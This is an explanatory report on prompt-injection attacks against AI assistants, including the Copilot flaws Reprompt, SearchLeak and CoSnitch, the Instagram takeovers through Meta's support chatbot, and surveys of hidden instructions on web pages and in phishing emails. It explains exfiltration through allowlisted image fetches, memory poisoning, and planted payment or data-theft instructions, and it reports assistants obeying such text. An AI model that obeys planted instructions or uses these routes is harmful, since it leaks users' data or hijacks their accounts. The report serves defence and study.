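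The attacker's server could answer each request with a further instruction. In Varonis's example, these instructions collect the user's name, local time and location, whatever else Copilot knew about them, and a summary of their last conversation. Varonis says an attacker could also have asked about holiday plans or the files the user had opened that day. The link contained only the opening instruction, so inspecting it would not have revealed what data the attacker wanted. The exchange continued even if the victim closed the tab.

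Microsoft had fixed the flaw behind the Reprompt attack on Copilot by the time Underhill (2026) reported on it in mid-January in *Microsoft Copilot Reprompt Attack Enables Stealthy Data Exfiltration*. Varonis claims in its post that the attack gets around "enterprise security controls", but also says that the flaw did not affect companies using Microsoft 365 Copilot.

Varonis stresses that Reprompt, unlike EchoLeak, needed neither a question from the user nor connectors. But it did need a click on the attacker's link. Someone who never clicks on links in messages would therefore have been safe from Reprompt but exposed to EchoLeak. Someone who has a Copilot account but hardly uses it would have been safe from EchoLeak but exposed to Reprompt.

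### SearchLeak and the one-time codes

Five months later, Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) reported that links could also carry instructions into the version of Copilot for companies. Its Enterprise Search looks through an employee's mail, calendar and shared files. The victim clicked once on a link to a Microsoft site, which anti-phishing tools had no reason to block. Copilot then searched the mailbox and wrote what it found into the address of a picture.

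Microsoft also guarded against this by having Copilot turn any picture in an answer into plain text that the browser would not load, but Copilot did so only once the answer was complete. Answers appear on the screen while the model is still writing them, so the browser had already requested the picture before Copilot converted it.

The request then got past an allowlist in the same way as in EchoLeak. The list allowed Bing, Microsoft's search engine, which has a search-by-image feature that fetches a picture from any address it receives. The browser contacted Bing, and Bing contacted the attacker's server. Bing was already on the EchoLeak allowlist that Aim Labs had published a year earlier.

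In its demonstration, Varonis stole the subject line of an email, which matters because many services put one-time codes there. Varonis says an attacker could also have reached the text of messages, password reset links, meeting notes, and files on salaries or planned acquisitions.

One-time codes and reset links are more dangerous to lose than most emails, because a thief who gets one while it is still valid may be able to enter a service that the victim never linked to Copilot. A second login step offers little protection if its code arrives in a mailbox that the assistant can search. Varonis describes such takeovers as possible but does not report carrying one out.

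Microsoft had fixed the flaw, SearchLeak, by the time Varonis published its findings on 15 June 2026. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), dated 4 June, states that nobody had exploited it and that customers don't need to take any action. Microsoft rated the flaw critical but scored it at only 6.5, one point below the 7.5 that the US database gave EchoLeak. The ratings behind the two scores differ only because SearchLeak required a click from the victim.

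Varonis published a third attack, CoSnitch, in August 2026. It was again a one-click attack on Copilot Personal, but this time it reached linked accounts, including Gmail, Google Drive and Google Calendar. *CoSnitch* (2026) describes a test in which Copilot retrieved the text of an email with a password in it, and the researchers showed that Copilot could send what it found to an outside server. Normally, a link containing a question only fills the text box, and the user has to press Enter to send it. When the researchers asked Copilot why a link could not start a request by itself, its explanation revealed an undocumented setting that made a link do so.

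A separate weakness in CoSnitch let a web page plant lasting instructions in Copilot's memory when the user asked for a summary of the page. The instructions remained after a password change, and the user had to find and delete them in the memory settings.

Varonis reported CoSnitch in December 2025, and Microsoft released a fix on 18 August 2026. Varonis saw no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against real victims. United Nations University gives it a score of 8.8 and confirms that it affected only the consumer version.

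### One cause, or one product?

The attacks used different routes. EchoLeak worked because the model followed instructions in a document that it should have treated only as information. In Reprompt and SearchLeak, the software presented the attacker's words as the user's own request, so even a model that always ranked its user above any document would have followed them.

Gruss hopes that future models or agent designs will separate trusted instructions from untrusted data more clearly. This could have stopped EchoLeak, but it would not stop a link that fills in the user's side of the conversation. The application can prevent that attack much more simply, by showing the user the prompt and waiting for them to send it.

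Other companies' assistants have shown the same weakness. Varonis credits the security companies Tenable and LayerX with earlier research on links that carry prompts into ChatGPT and Perplexity, and has reported a one-click leak in the software company Atlassian's assistant. Many of these findings concern Copilot, probably in part because Varonis has examined it so often.

The attacks are more alike in how they got data out. EchoLeak and SearchLeak both sent it through a picture, using a Microsoft service that forwarded the request. The allowlists they bypassed checked the site that the browser contacted, but not where that site forwarded the request. Reprompt needed neither a picture nor a forwarding service, because Copilot opened the attacker's address itself. Copilot's protection checked only the first request, much as the protection in SearchLeak checked only the finished answer.

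In July 2025, a month after EchoLeak became public, Microsoft wrote that it responds to each report by protecting against the whole class of problem, including variants. SearchLeak, which was similar enough to EchoLeak to count as a variant, still worked the following year. Varonis now advises companies to review their allowlists for any site that fetches web addresses that other people supply. The review needs repeating because a site already on the list can add such a feature later.

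## How did attackers take over Instagram accounts by asking Meta's support chatbot?

In April and May 2026, attackers took over Instagram accounts by asking Meta's AI support assistant to help them get in. The assistant sent recovery messages to email addresses that the attackers supplied. Meta later said that up to 20,225 people were affected. AgentFlayer, EchoLeak and the Varonis attacks on Copilot were demonstrations, but this attack is confirmed to have harmed people. The victims had not linked any account to an assistant. Meta ran both the assistant and the accounts, so people could lose their accounts through the support chat even if they had never used it.

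### An assistant for people who cannot log in

Meta had good reason to want faster account recovery. In a September lawsuit, the *Class Action Complaint* (2024), users alleged that Meta had cut its support staff so deeply that it did nothing for people who lost accounts to hackers. They cited a letter in which several state attorneys general reported that complaints about account takeovers had risen by 270% to 740% in a year. By the end of 2025, Meta was presenting AI as part of the solution. Its *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) reported that the success rate for recovering hacked accounts had risen by more than 30% in the US and Canada that year.

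Meta then launched the AI support assistant on Facebook and Instagram in March 2026. Meta (2026) promised that the assistant would typically respond in under five seconds and would carry out some requests itself, such as resetting a password. The company had also started offering it to people who could not log in, beginning with certain cases in the US and Canada. People who claim to be locked out are the hardest to help safely because, unlike logged-in users, they have not given a password and may be lying about owning the account.

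### From a chat to a new password

On 31 May, a video of the method began to spread on the messaging service Telegram. It showed the attacker first using a VPN, a service that makes internet traffic appear to come from another place, to seem to be near the target's home town, according to the security news site Krebs on Security (2026). This was meant to avoid setting off Instagram's automated account protections, according to a news report quoted in *Hacking Meta's AI Chatbot* (Schneier, 2026).

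The attacker then requested a password reset for the target's account, chose to chat with the assistant, and asked it to add a new email address to the account. The assistant sent a one-time code to that address. After the attacker entered the code in the chat, a button for setting a new password appeared.

The code showed only that the attacker could read mail at the address they had just supplied. Nothing in the process checked whether that address belonged to the account's owner, as Meta confirmed in a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, *Incident Notification* (2026). The software should have rejected the request when the new address differed from the one on file, but it sent the recovery message anyway.

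Meta's letter describes a reset link sent by email, while the video shows a code and a button. The attackers may have used more than one version of the method, or Meta may have simplified its description. The missing comparison would explain both versions.

In its March announcement, Meta had described a separate AI system meant to catch takeovers. In the company's example, the system had detected a login from a new location, then a changed password and edits to the profile. A VPN hides the change of location. Meta's letter does not mention this system, so it is unclear whether the system was monitoring the hijacked accounts.

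### Defaced profiles and stolen names

The first press report, 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access to High-Profile Instagram*, appeared on 1 June. It named three hijacked accounts, those of the Obama White House, the cosmetics chain Sephora, and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force, John Bentivegna. Intruders briefly covered the two government-related accounts with pro-Iranian images and messages. NDTV's *Hackers Trick Meta's AI To Infiltrate Instagram Accounts* added Jane Manchun Wong, a security researcher and former Meta engineer, who wrote that someone had changed her password and that the app kept logging her out.

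Meta did not name any victims in its letter, so the evidence linking these accounts to the support assistant is the timing and the attackers' own claims, although the Telegram account that posted the video also shared screenshots of defaced profiles.

Other attackers wanted the usernames. Instagram usernames made up of a few letters or one common word are scarce, and The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* reported that one can sell for six figures. Some changed hands within minutes and went on sale on Telegram. The hackers claimed the stolen names were worth more than half a million dollars. Someone with a short username and few followers could therefore be as attractive a target as a well-known organisation.

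### What Meta told the states

Meta reported the incident to state authorities on 5 June. The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people affected, including 30 in Maine. Whittaker (2026) wrote in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked by abusing its AI* that Meta had notified "at least" that many people, and other outlets repeated the figure as a minimum.

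That wording is wrong in two ways. The listing gives 19 June as the date of the formal notices to users, two weeks after the filing, although Instagram had already sent some people password alerts. The figure is also a maximum. Meta counted users without two-factor authentication whose passwords had been reset through the tool and whose accounts an intruder had probably entered. SecurityWeek's *Meta says 20000 Instagram accounts hacked via AI tool abuse* reported Meta's caveat that some of these people may have been owners recovering their own accounts.

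ClaimDepot's *Meta Data Breach Impacts 20,225 U.S. Instagram Users* (2026) describes all 20,225 affected users as Americans, but Maine's listing does not. Meta reported 30 affected users in Maine and 37 in Nebraska, which together have about 1% of the US population. If those states were typical, the national total would be closer to 7,000, and most of the victims would have been in other countries. Two small states are too few for a reliable estimate, but they make ClaimDepot's description doubtful.

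An intruder could have seen the owner's email address or phone number, date of birth, posts, activity history and direct messages. The messages also expose everyone who wrote to the owner, and Meta's count does not include those people. Meta told Nebraska that it did not know what personal information, if any, the attackers had looked at.

The list of exposed data also includes "connected accounts and linked services". These are services tied to the Instagram profile, not accounts that a user had let an AI assistant access. Whittaker took the phrase to mean that attackers could take over the linked accounts. Meta's wording supports a narrower reading, that an intruder could see information about those accounts from inside Instagram. Meta did not say in the letter whether anyone could have used a hijacked profile to enter another service.

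### Did the attack get past two-factor authentication?

Two-factor authentication requires a second proof at login besides the password, such as a code sent to the owner's phone. In its first report, The Decoder wrote that the attack bypassed this check entirely, but Tangermann (2026) wrote in *Meta’s AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access to Other People’s Instagram* that the new email address let the attackers complete the check.

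Krebs on Security reported the opposite on the same day, writing that the hackers who released the video had said the method failed on accounts with two-factor authentication. Meta said the same in its letter, and Techdirt's *Meta Admits Its ‘AI’ Helped Hackers Compromise 20,000 Instagram Accounts* (2026) later reported it too. The hackers' admission is strong evidence because people who advertise a hacking method have good reason to exaggerate it. The figure of 20,225 is not evidence either way, because Meta left accounts with two-factor authentication out of the count.

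The early mistake probably came from the one-time code in the video, which looks like a second factor. The assistant sent that code to the attacker's address as part of the reset, whereas the real second factor went to the owner later, at login.

Two-factor authentication stopped attackers from logging in, but apparently not from changing the password. According to Meta, the faulty software could send a reset link for any account, and this check blocked the attacker only at login. An owner with two-factor authentication could therefore still have found that the old password no longer worked. Krebs on Security judged that even codes sent by text message, the weakest form Instagram offers, would probably have kept an attacker out.

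### When it began and when it stopped

According to Maine's listing, the breach began on 17 April and was discovered on 31 May, a little over six weeks later. Techdirt described it as "three-week long", which is too short. Tangermann, citing Telegram messages that 404 Media had reviewed, wrote that the flaw had existed for several months.

Abuse could have begun before 17 April, since Meta was already offering the assistant to some locked-out users by 19 March. But the evidence for earlier abuse comes from chat groups where hackers boast and sell. Meta's date of 17 April is better supported because the company has records of password resets. However, Meta does not explain in its letter to Nebraska how it determined that date, and the first misuse a company finds in its records is not always the first that occurred.

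It is also unclear when the attacks ended. Meta wrote in its letter that it disabled the tool on 31 May, the day it discovered the abuse, and a spokesman, Andy Stone, said the next day that the problem was fixed. But The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* cites a TechCrunch report that on 2 June more users reported losing their accounts and members of the Telegram channels claimed the method still worked.

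The new reports do not prove that the fix failed. Some owners may have lost their accounts days earlier and noticed only on Tuesday. Meta was also requiring affected users to complete a security check before they could log in again, which could look like another attack to someone who had not heard about it. And a seller of stolen accounts has a motive to say the method still works.

### A tricked chatbot, or a missing check?

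Most press accounts said that attackers had tricked the chatbot. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, told Krebs on Security that AI bots are as eager to help as human support staff and as easy to persuade. Schneier concluded that chatbots built on language models are not trustworthy enough for this job. He thought Meta had probably blocked one tactic, but that there were many others and no way to block them as a class.

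Meta disputes where the fault lay, telling the states that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and that a bug in a separate code path had left the email addresses unchecked. A code path is a sequence of steps in conventional software, so by Meta's account the language model did not cause the failure.

Meta's explanation better accounts for how easy the attack was. Zenity Labs had put its instructions to ChatGPT inside a story, but the attacker in the Instagram video made a short, plain request. The only real deception was about the attacker's location, and it was meant to fool Instagram's automated protections, not the model. If the software had compared the two addresses, it would have refused the request however it was worded. An ordinary web form connected to the same faulty code would presumably have sent the links too.

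Still, "functioned as intended" is a generous description of the tool. Meta chose to let an assistant take an address from an unidentified person and use it to start a password reset, and for six weeks Meta did not notice that nothing was checking the address. Willison blamed this design, which let a chatbot skip through the entire recovery process. The letter is also inconsistent, since it first places the vulnerability in the "AI-assisted account recovery system" and then describes the tool as working properly.

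The press version does explain why nothing on the chat side stopped the attack. A support worker who kept getting requests to move famous accounts to unfamiliar addresses might have grown suspicious, although fraudsters have talked many human staff into the same mistake. An assistant that treats each conversation separately can't detect that pattern, and it can repeat an error thousands of times before anyone checks.

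The available evidence suggests that the software around the chatbot failed, and that Meta's design made the failure easy to exploit. No outsider has verified Meta's account of the bug, because the company has published neither the faulty code nor the chatbot's instructions. But Meta gave that account in a formal notice to a state attorney general, and the attackers' video is consistent with it.

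Schneier's warning applies more to cases that a simple comparison of addresses cannot settle. Sending recovery messages only to the address on file would stop this attack however the request was worded, but it would also block owners who have lost access to that mailbox or whose address a hacker has already replaced. According to the security blog Cybersecguru, which Krebs on Security quotes, Meta built the assistant partly to reconnect lost email addresses. In those cases, a person or a system has to judge other evidence of identity, and an attacker could persuade a language model that makes this judgement alone.

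### Does this count as prompt injection?

Experts disagree about whether the attack was prompt injection. According to the AI company Arthur, Aiden Sinnott, a researcher at the security company Sophos, called it a form of prompt injection because it manipulated a chatbot into harmful actions. Willison thought it hardly qualified.

The attackers typed their requests into the chat themselves, so the attack was clearly not indirect prompt injection. It was direct prompt injection if Meta had told the assistant to send recovery messages only to known addresses and the attackers got it to ignore that instruction. If Meta had told it to pass on whatever address the person gave and leave the checking to other software, then the assistant did exactly what it was told, and the attack was not prompt injection. Meta's statement points to the second case.

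The older term "confused deputy" fits either way, because the assistant could start a reset on accounts that the attackers had no right to access, and it did so at their request. The distinction matters in practice because genuine owners ask for the same thing in much the same words, so a filter that looks for malicious instructions would have found little to flag.

### Repairs and legal consequences

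When Meta disabled the tool, it also cancelled every outstanding reset link the faulty software had produced. It then required the owners of all potentially affected accounts to prove their identity before logging in, and told them to choose new passwords. The company said that before relaunching the assistant, it would fix the check so that the software compares email addresses before any reset begins. It was also reviewing similar recovery processes on its other platforms and planned to advise affected users to turn on two-factor authentication. According to Maine's listing, Meta did not offer them identity theft protection.

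People who had lost accounts told 404 Media that they had no way to reach a human about the problem. Meta did not mention adding a way to reach one in its letter to Nebraska.

The state filings are breach notices and impose no penalty. It is unclear whether any regulator or court has since acted on the incident. The class action from 2024 is about hijackings that happened before the assistant existed. The users in that case argue that Meta broke its contract by not providing the security and support it promised, and people who lost accounts through the assistant could try a similar argument.

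## Are criminals using hidden instructions, or mainly researchers?

The Instagram takeovers had real victims but did not involve hidden instructions. There are no known victims of AgentFlayer or EchoLeak, which did use them. To learn whether criminals also plant hidden instructions, several security teams have searched places where an assistant might read them, mostly public web pages because outsiders cannot search a company's mailboxes. They found thousands, most apparently written by website owners who wanted to annoy, block or influence AI systems.

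### Google's search of the web

In April 2026 Google published the results of a search for prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Each monthly snapshot contains two to three billion pages, including many blogs and forums but hardly any social media.

Google screened the pages in three stages. Software first picked out pages with phrases typical of prompt injection. Google then used its Gemini model to assess what each suspicious passage was for and whether it fitted the rest of the page. Finally, people reviewed the results. The later stages were necessary because most pages with those phrases were research papers, blog posts and security articles about prompt injection rather than attempts at it.

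Many of the remaining instructions were pranks, such as an invisible line telling assistants to change their tone. Some site owners wanted AI summaries of their pages to include useful context, and others wanted assistants to recommend their business. Still others tried to keep AI systems away, in one case by luring them to a page that never finishes loading.

Google labelled two kinds of instruction as malicious: those meant to steal data and those meant to destroy it. It found only a few aimed at theft, and its example was a site owner's experiment. It thought the commands to delete a user's files were unlikely to work. Researchers had published more advanced data-theft prompts in 2025, which anyone could have copied, but Google found no significant number of them on the web.

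Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no absolute figures, so the rise could have been from 50 cases to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600. Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated, because assistants can now do more for an attacker and AI is making attacks cheaper to run.

AI News (2026) reported that web pages were "actively hijacking" companies' AI agents and attributed the warning to Google's researchers. The researchers found attempts to do this, but they searched only the pages, not the assistants that visited them, so they could not tell whether any assistant had obeyed the instructions.

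### Fifteen thousand planted instructions

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, published the kind of detailed counts that Google had left out. They searched about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot, 1.2 billion web addresses, for almost 4,000 phrases. They checked the matches in groups of similar ones and found that fewer than half were real instructions. This left 12,075 instructions on 9,676 pages, about one page in 124,000, across only 285 websites.

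The team found more instructions with Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected computers, which brought the total to about 15,300 instructions on 11,700 pages. The larger total helps show what people use the instructions for, but not how common they are, because the team searched these two services specifically for pages with the telltale phrases.

| Purpose | Instructions |
|---|---|
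| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce gibberish | 8,894 |
| Protect personal information or copyrighted text | 4,093 |
| Expose AI bots, for example by getting them to include a certain word | 3,096 |
| Replace the AI system's task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, a website or a job candidate | 1,521 |
| Obtain data | 13 |

Some instructions had more than one purpose, so these numbers add up to more than the total. Of the 13 instructions meant to obtain data, nine targeted the AI system's own instructions and only four targeted other secrets.

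About 70% of all the instructions were in parts of a page that browsers do not display, such as comments in the code or technical information that the server sends with the page. Placing instructions there is not necessarily a sign of bad intent, because website owners have long used these parts for messages to search engines.

Around 78% of the instructions were in the website's own content, so the site's operator had presumably put them there. Another 20% were in material that other people had placed on the site, such as job advertisements, and just over 1% were in comments and similar posts. The Internet Archive had saved many of the same pages a year earlier, and two-thirds of those copies already contained an instruction. The increase that Google measured could still be real, because it concerned only malicious instructions, which were a small share of the total.

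Both searches looked for known phrases, so they would have missed attackers who avoid those phrases. Aim's email to Copilot, which read like an ordinary workplace note, would probably have escaped both. Khodayari and colleagues also warn that a website can show an instruction only to AI agents and a harmless page to everyone else, including Common Crawl. The counts are therefore less complete for the work of skilled attackers than for crude instructions. Neither search covered private mailboxes or shared files, where AgentFlayer and EchoLeak would have left traces.

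### How often the instructions worked

Khodayari and colleagues also tested 100 of the instructions on 13 models. They gave each model the page in four different forms, asked for a summary, and read all 5,200 answers to see whether the model had followed the planted instruction instead. The models followed it in 81 trials, or 1.6%. The closed commercial models, such as OpenAI's, did so in 5 of 800 trials.

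The small models did worst, following the hidden instructions in 8% of trials when they received the page as plain text. As with AgentFlayer's document, plain text doesn't show which passages were hidden. Across all the models, the rate was 3.9% for plain text and 1.1% when they received the page's code.

The rate was lowest, at 0.2%, when the models received the server's complete response. That figure makes the models look better than they were, since in about a quarter of those trials the model gave no usable answer, usually because the text was too long for it. In six of the 5,200 trials, a model pointed out the planted instruction and followed it anyway, for instance by switching to German.

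These rates show how well typical instructions from the web work on a model that can only write a summary. They are little help in predicting how well a careful attack would work on an assistant with access to a mailbox, because most of the instructions were crude, few if any of the 100 can have been attempts to obtain data, and the models had no accounts or tools to misuse.

### Scam pages on live sites

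At least one scammer has tried hidden instructions on a live website. In December 2025, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported a page that advertised "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented reader comments. The page also contained 24 hidden attempts to persuade an AI ad checker to approve it, labelled in the code by technique.

The target was an advertising platform, not anyone's linked account. In *Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026), Unit 42 wrote that it knew of no confirmed case of such an attack fooling an ad checker in actual use.

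The same report describes pages that contained instructions for AI agents to buy running shoes, donate money, send $5,000 to a stranger or delete a database. Unit 42 could not see which instructions had worked, so it rated each case by its apparent purpose. The request to delete a database is therefore rated "critical", although it can do damage only if an agent with database access follows it. Another "critical" case is a visible line in the footer of a personal website, which Unit 42 interpreted as an attempt to obtain sensitive information.

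In April 2026 another security company, Forcepoint, reported ten instructions it had found on live sites. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*, one told AI systems to credit a particular person with the page's content and recommend him for consulting work. Others asked for a secret API key, tried to delete files or gave full directions for a $5,000 PayPal payment. Forcepoint's researcher Mayur Sewani argued that the exact amount and steps in the payment request showed it was ready for use and not a test. The details show that whoever wrote it took some trouble, but that could have been a prankster.

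That payment request probably appears in both companies' reports. OffSeq's *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) lists Forcepoint's sites, including one where Unit 42 had already found a request for $5,000. If so, adding the two reports together would count that page twice.

Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that Forcepoint also found the same templates on several sites and took this as a sign of organised tooling. That reading is less convincing because Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of all the instructions, including the thousands meant only to produce gibberish or protect content, so people with no criminal purpose also copy from one another. Help Net Security adds that neither Google nor Forcepoint found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

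A third report, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026), points to a clearer financial motive. It reported in July that the security company Zscaler had found sites with hidden text meant to push AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

Palo Alto Networks and Forcepoint both sell security products, and the report from Palo Alto's Unit 42 names several of the company's own. This commercial interest is a reason to treat words such as "weaponized" and "critical" with caution, though not to doubt that the pages exist. The pages are attempted attacks, and neither company is known to have confirmed that an assistant obeyed one.

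### Emails written for two readers

The phishing emails that Barracuda reported in October 2026 are more relevant to linked accounts, because an assistant that summarises a mailbox reads whatever strangers send there. Mascellino describes one that looked like internal mail. The sender's and recipient's addresses were identical, and the email came from a public-sector domain and carried a spam score that marked it as trustworthy.

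The email had a password-protected attachment, which security software has difficulty scanning, and gave the reader the password. It also contained hidden text intended to make an AI assistant's summary describe the email as legitimate or urgent. A person who had ignored the message might then open it because of the summary.

Barracuda also described an invoice email with hidden instructions for the assistant to add a false priority to its summary, a change to a supplier's payment details. Because the employee would send the money, the attacker would not need a way to extract data, and the assistant would only need permission to read. The image checks and allowlists that OpenAI and Microsoft built to stop leaks would not prevent this.

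*Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant* (Arntz, 2026) quotes Apollo Raines, who develops an AI service for reviewing code. Raines thinks people have learned to distrust email but not their AI assistants. If so, a false warning in an assistant's summary could be more persuasive than the same words in the email.

Arntz points out that whether the hidden text reaches the model depends on how each tool prepares an email for it. Barracuda did not disclose how widespread the campaign was. Neither Mascellino nor Arntz mentions an assistant that obeyed one of these emails or an employee who lost money because of one, so the emails remain attempts. Barracuda's findings do not concern a flaw in one named product, so there is no single fix to report.

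### Tools for sale

Criminals have also begun to sell tools for making such messages. In July 2026 the security company Proofpoint reported finding them on closed criminal forums, with subscriptions starting at around $150 a month. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* lists generators for emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages with built-in instructions.

The calendar invitations take advantage of calendars that show events before the recipient accepts them, as happened in Proofpoint's example. The agenda in that invitation contained instructions for any assistant summarising the meeting to upload data to a place the attacker controlled and then delete the instructions.

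Proofpoint calls the tools "still experimental". In one PDF, the sellers had put the instructions in a part of the file that an assistant might never process. Proofpoint also showed that none of the many antivirus programs used to scan the PDF flagged it, which is unsurprising because the only harmful content was a sentence of text.

An advertisement is not evidence that anyone has bought the tool or that it works. The press reports that followed in August, including Underhill's (2026) *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, rely on Proofpoint's research and add no independent evidence of criminal use.

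Proofpoint suspects that criminals have been slow to target AI systems because deceiving people still works so well. Barracuda's emails fit this explanation, since whoever wrote them still relied on a person to open the attachment or pay the invoice.

Some hostile groups already use prompt injection for other purposes. One group put a prompt in its malware to interfere with AI tools that analyse code, according to The Hacker News' *Russia-Aligned UAC-0099 Plants Nuclear Weapon Prompt in Malware to Disrupt AI Analysis* (2026).

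### When a cloud company asks for the data

In December 2026 a developer reported on a Chinese forum that Alibaba Cloud, a large Chinese provider of computing services, was sending instructions to his AI agent. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) describes how some requests made through the company's official tool began to fail after about an hour of normal use. Some of the replies contained a long block of English text instructing the agent to provide information that Alibaba didn't need to answer the requests: the computer's login name, the developer's email address, the location of the project's code, and the agent's task and operating instructions.

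The developer repeated the requests with a separate program that verified the server's identity and still received the text. This suggests that the text came from Alibaba's own service rather than a tampered copy of the tool, although another forum user could not reproduce the result.

Alibaba then confirmed that it had sent the text. It said that the developer's agent had made requests at a high rate, and that the text was a countermeasure meant to separate suspicious automated traffic from ordinary use. This explanation is incomplete, because the developer also received the text after a single request. Alibaba promised to stop sending countermeasures in the form of prompts.

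The developer gave Alibaba none of the information. The Hacker News found no sign that any other agent had provided it, and Alibaba has not said whether it received any data.

From its wording alone, Alibaba's message looks more like data theft than almost anything Google or Khodayari and colleagues found on the web. It asked an agent for personal details without asking the user. But Alibaba is a well-known company and says it was protecting its service. A researcher who found the same text on an anonymous website would probably have blamed a criminal, and a user whose agent complied would have given up the same data whoever wrote the message.

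### Why incident counts mislead

A public catalogue of AI incidents may not be a reliable measure of the problem, because it can record a demonstration as actual harm. In the OECD monitor's entry for AgentFlayer, an AI-generated explanation says the demonstration meets the criteria for an "AI Incident" and indicates "realized harm", but also says the attack "could have" led to harm. The OECD adds a notice that the information does not represent its official views, but anyone who copies only the classification will miss that notice.

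OECD's *Over One Million Phishing Emails Evade AI Security via Text Salting* (2026) is another entry in the catalogue. A count of entries gives this campaign of more than a million emails the same weight as AgentFlayer, a demonstration by a few researchers. The senders hid harmless text in their emails to make them look innocent to security filters. They gave no instructions to an assistant, so the campaign wasn't prompt injection, but a search of the catalogue for emails with hidden text would still find it.

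Counts of published flaws have a different problem, which is that they depend on how hard researchers are looking. *The Summer of Johann* (Willison, 2025) describes how Johann Rehberger published one report a day in August 2025, on products including ChatGPT, Cursor and GitHub Copilot. One person's work would therefore cause a surge in a chart of reported flaws that month. The flaws were real, but the surge would not be evidence of what criminals were doing.

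Catalogues can also be too low. An entry usually starts with a news article, and a theft that nobody notices produces no article.

### Would anyone notice a theft?

There is little public evidence that anyone has used hidden instructions to steal data from real people's linked accounts. In July 2026 Proofpoint wrote that the vast majority of reports on prompt injection came from research and speculation rather than observed attacks. Steve Wilson, quoted by the security company ReversingLabs, says evidence of broad use by attackers is still limited, although there are signs that they are experimenting. These assessments deserve some weight because companies that sell protection have little reason to play down a threat.

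According to TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code*, from August 2026, AI tools installed code on corporate networks because web documentation had pointed to it. Researchers found 120 domains with unclaimed references of this kind that criminals could have exploited. The case concerns tools that install software, not assistants that read a linked mailbox, but it makes it harder to dismiss the demonstrations as something that works only in a laboratory.

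Neither the user nor a security team would be likely to notice a theft from a linked account, as KnowBe4's *Prompt Injection and the Rise of Agentic Risk* points out. The thief takes only a copy, so the original documents would still be in place. The calendar invitation that Proofpoint found for sale would even have the assistant remove the instructions afterwards.

The Instagram attackers could not stay hidden, because owners were locked out and strangers' images appeared on well-known profiles. By contrast, someone whose assistant had leaked an API key might notice only weeks later, when an unexpected bill arrived. They would then know that somebody had the key, but would have no particular reason to suspect a document they had once asked the assistant to summarise.

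Even so, thieves who want money usually have to sell or use what they steal, which leaves traces. The Instagram attackers shared a video of their method and offered stolen usernames on Telegram. Proofpoint watches the forums where criminals might advertise data stolen through AI assistants, and in July 2026 it described tools, tests and plans there, but no stolen data for sale. The lack of such sales makes widespread theft for profit unlikely up to that point. It is much weaker evidence against spying, or against theft by someone who wanted one company's files and had no need to advertise.

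The companies that run the assistants could look for such cases if they keep records of what an assistant read and which addresses it then contacted.

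## Why do simple filters miss these attacks?

Input filters can miss hidden instructions because the words alone often do not reveal whether a request is malicious. An attacker can also keep rewording a message until it passes. Aim Labs' email got past Microsoft's filter in Copilot because the message read like a note to staff. A filter would still be the most convenient defence, since a company could put one in front of any assistant without changing how people work.

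### Phrase lists, classifiers and written warnings

The simplest filter blocks any incoming text that contains a phrase on a fixed list. It is fast, and anyone can look up which phrase caused a file to be blocked. But it cannot recognise the same instruction in different words. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises developers to be wary of such lists, because attackers can rephrase an attack in infinitely many ways. Phrase lists also block innocent text, such as a newsletter that quotes an attack to warn about it. Google encountered this problem in its search of the web.

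A trained classifier, the kind of filter Microsoft used in Copilot, can catch an attack without an exact match. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested four of these classifiers. The three whose design is public are small language models trained on harmless prompts and known attacks. A classifier gives each text a score, and the software blocks the text if the score reaches a threshold set by the operator. It can catch new wording that resembles its training examples, but it is much less reliable on attacks that look unlike them. It also often receives only the text, without the user's request or the sender's identity.

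A developer can write a warning into the model's instructions, such as never to reveal passwords or never to obey orders found in an email. This is not strictly a filter, because it blocks nothing. Some developers also put marks around parts of the text, or repeat the user's request after the outside material to keep the model on task. The model has access to the whole conversation, so it can in principle detect that a request is unrelated to what the user wanted. But the warning is only more text in the same string as the attack, and the model that should enforce it is the one the attacker is trying to mislead.

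### The same sentence from two senders

Suppose a finance director types a request to send the latest budget to the auditor and gives an email address. The assistant should do it. If the same sentence arrives in an email from a stranger, with the stranger's address in it, an assistant that obeys will send the budget to a thief. A filter that examines only the sentence has to pass both or block both, because the difference lies in who wrote it and whether that person is entitled to the budget.

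Knowing who sent an email does not always show whether the assistant should act on it. If the director asks the assistant to deal with the morning's emails, and one is a genuine request from the auditor, the director wants the assistant to act on an outsider's words. A rule against acting on any email would stop the thief, but it would also remove much of the reason for linking a mailbox.

Attackers can evade simple filters by writing instructions that look like routine office work. Nasr and colleagues found that many of the injections that got past the detectors were not obviously harmful and did not clearly try to override the user. To catch them, the detectors would have had to flag many more legitimate messages, and they already raised more false alarms than the other defences in the study.

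Training a model to be suspicious has the same problem. A model could resist data theft by distrusting every request to upload a file, but users ask for uploads too. Ye and colleagues argue that this defence makes a model worse at following real instructions and moves control from the user to the model's own judgement of what to allow.

### Why the SQL remedy does not carry over

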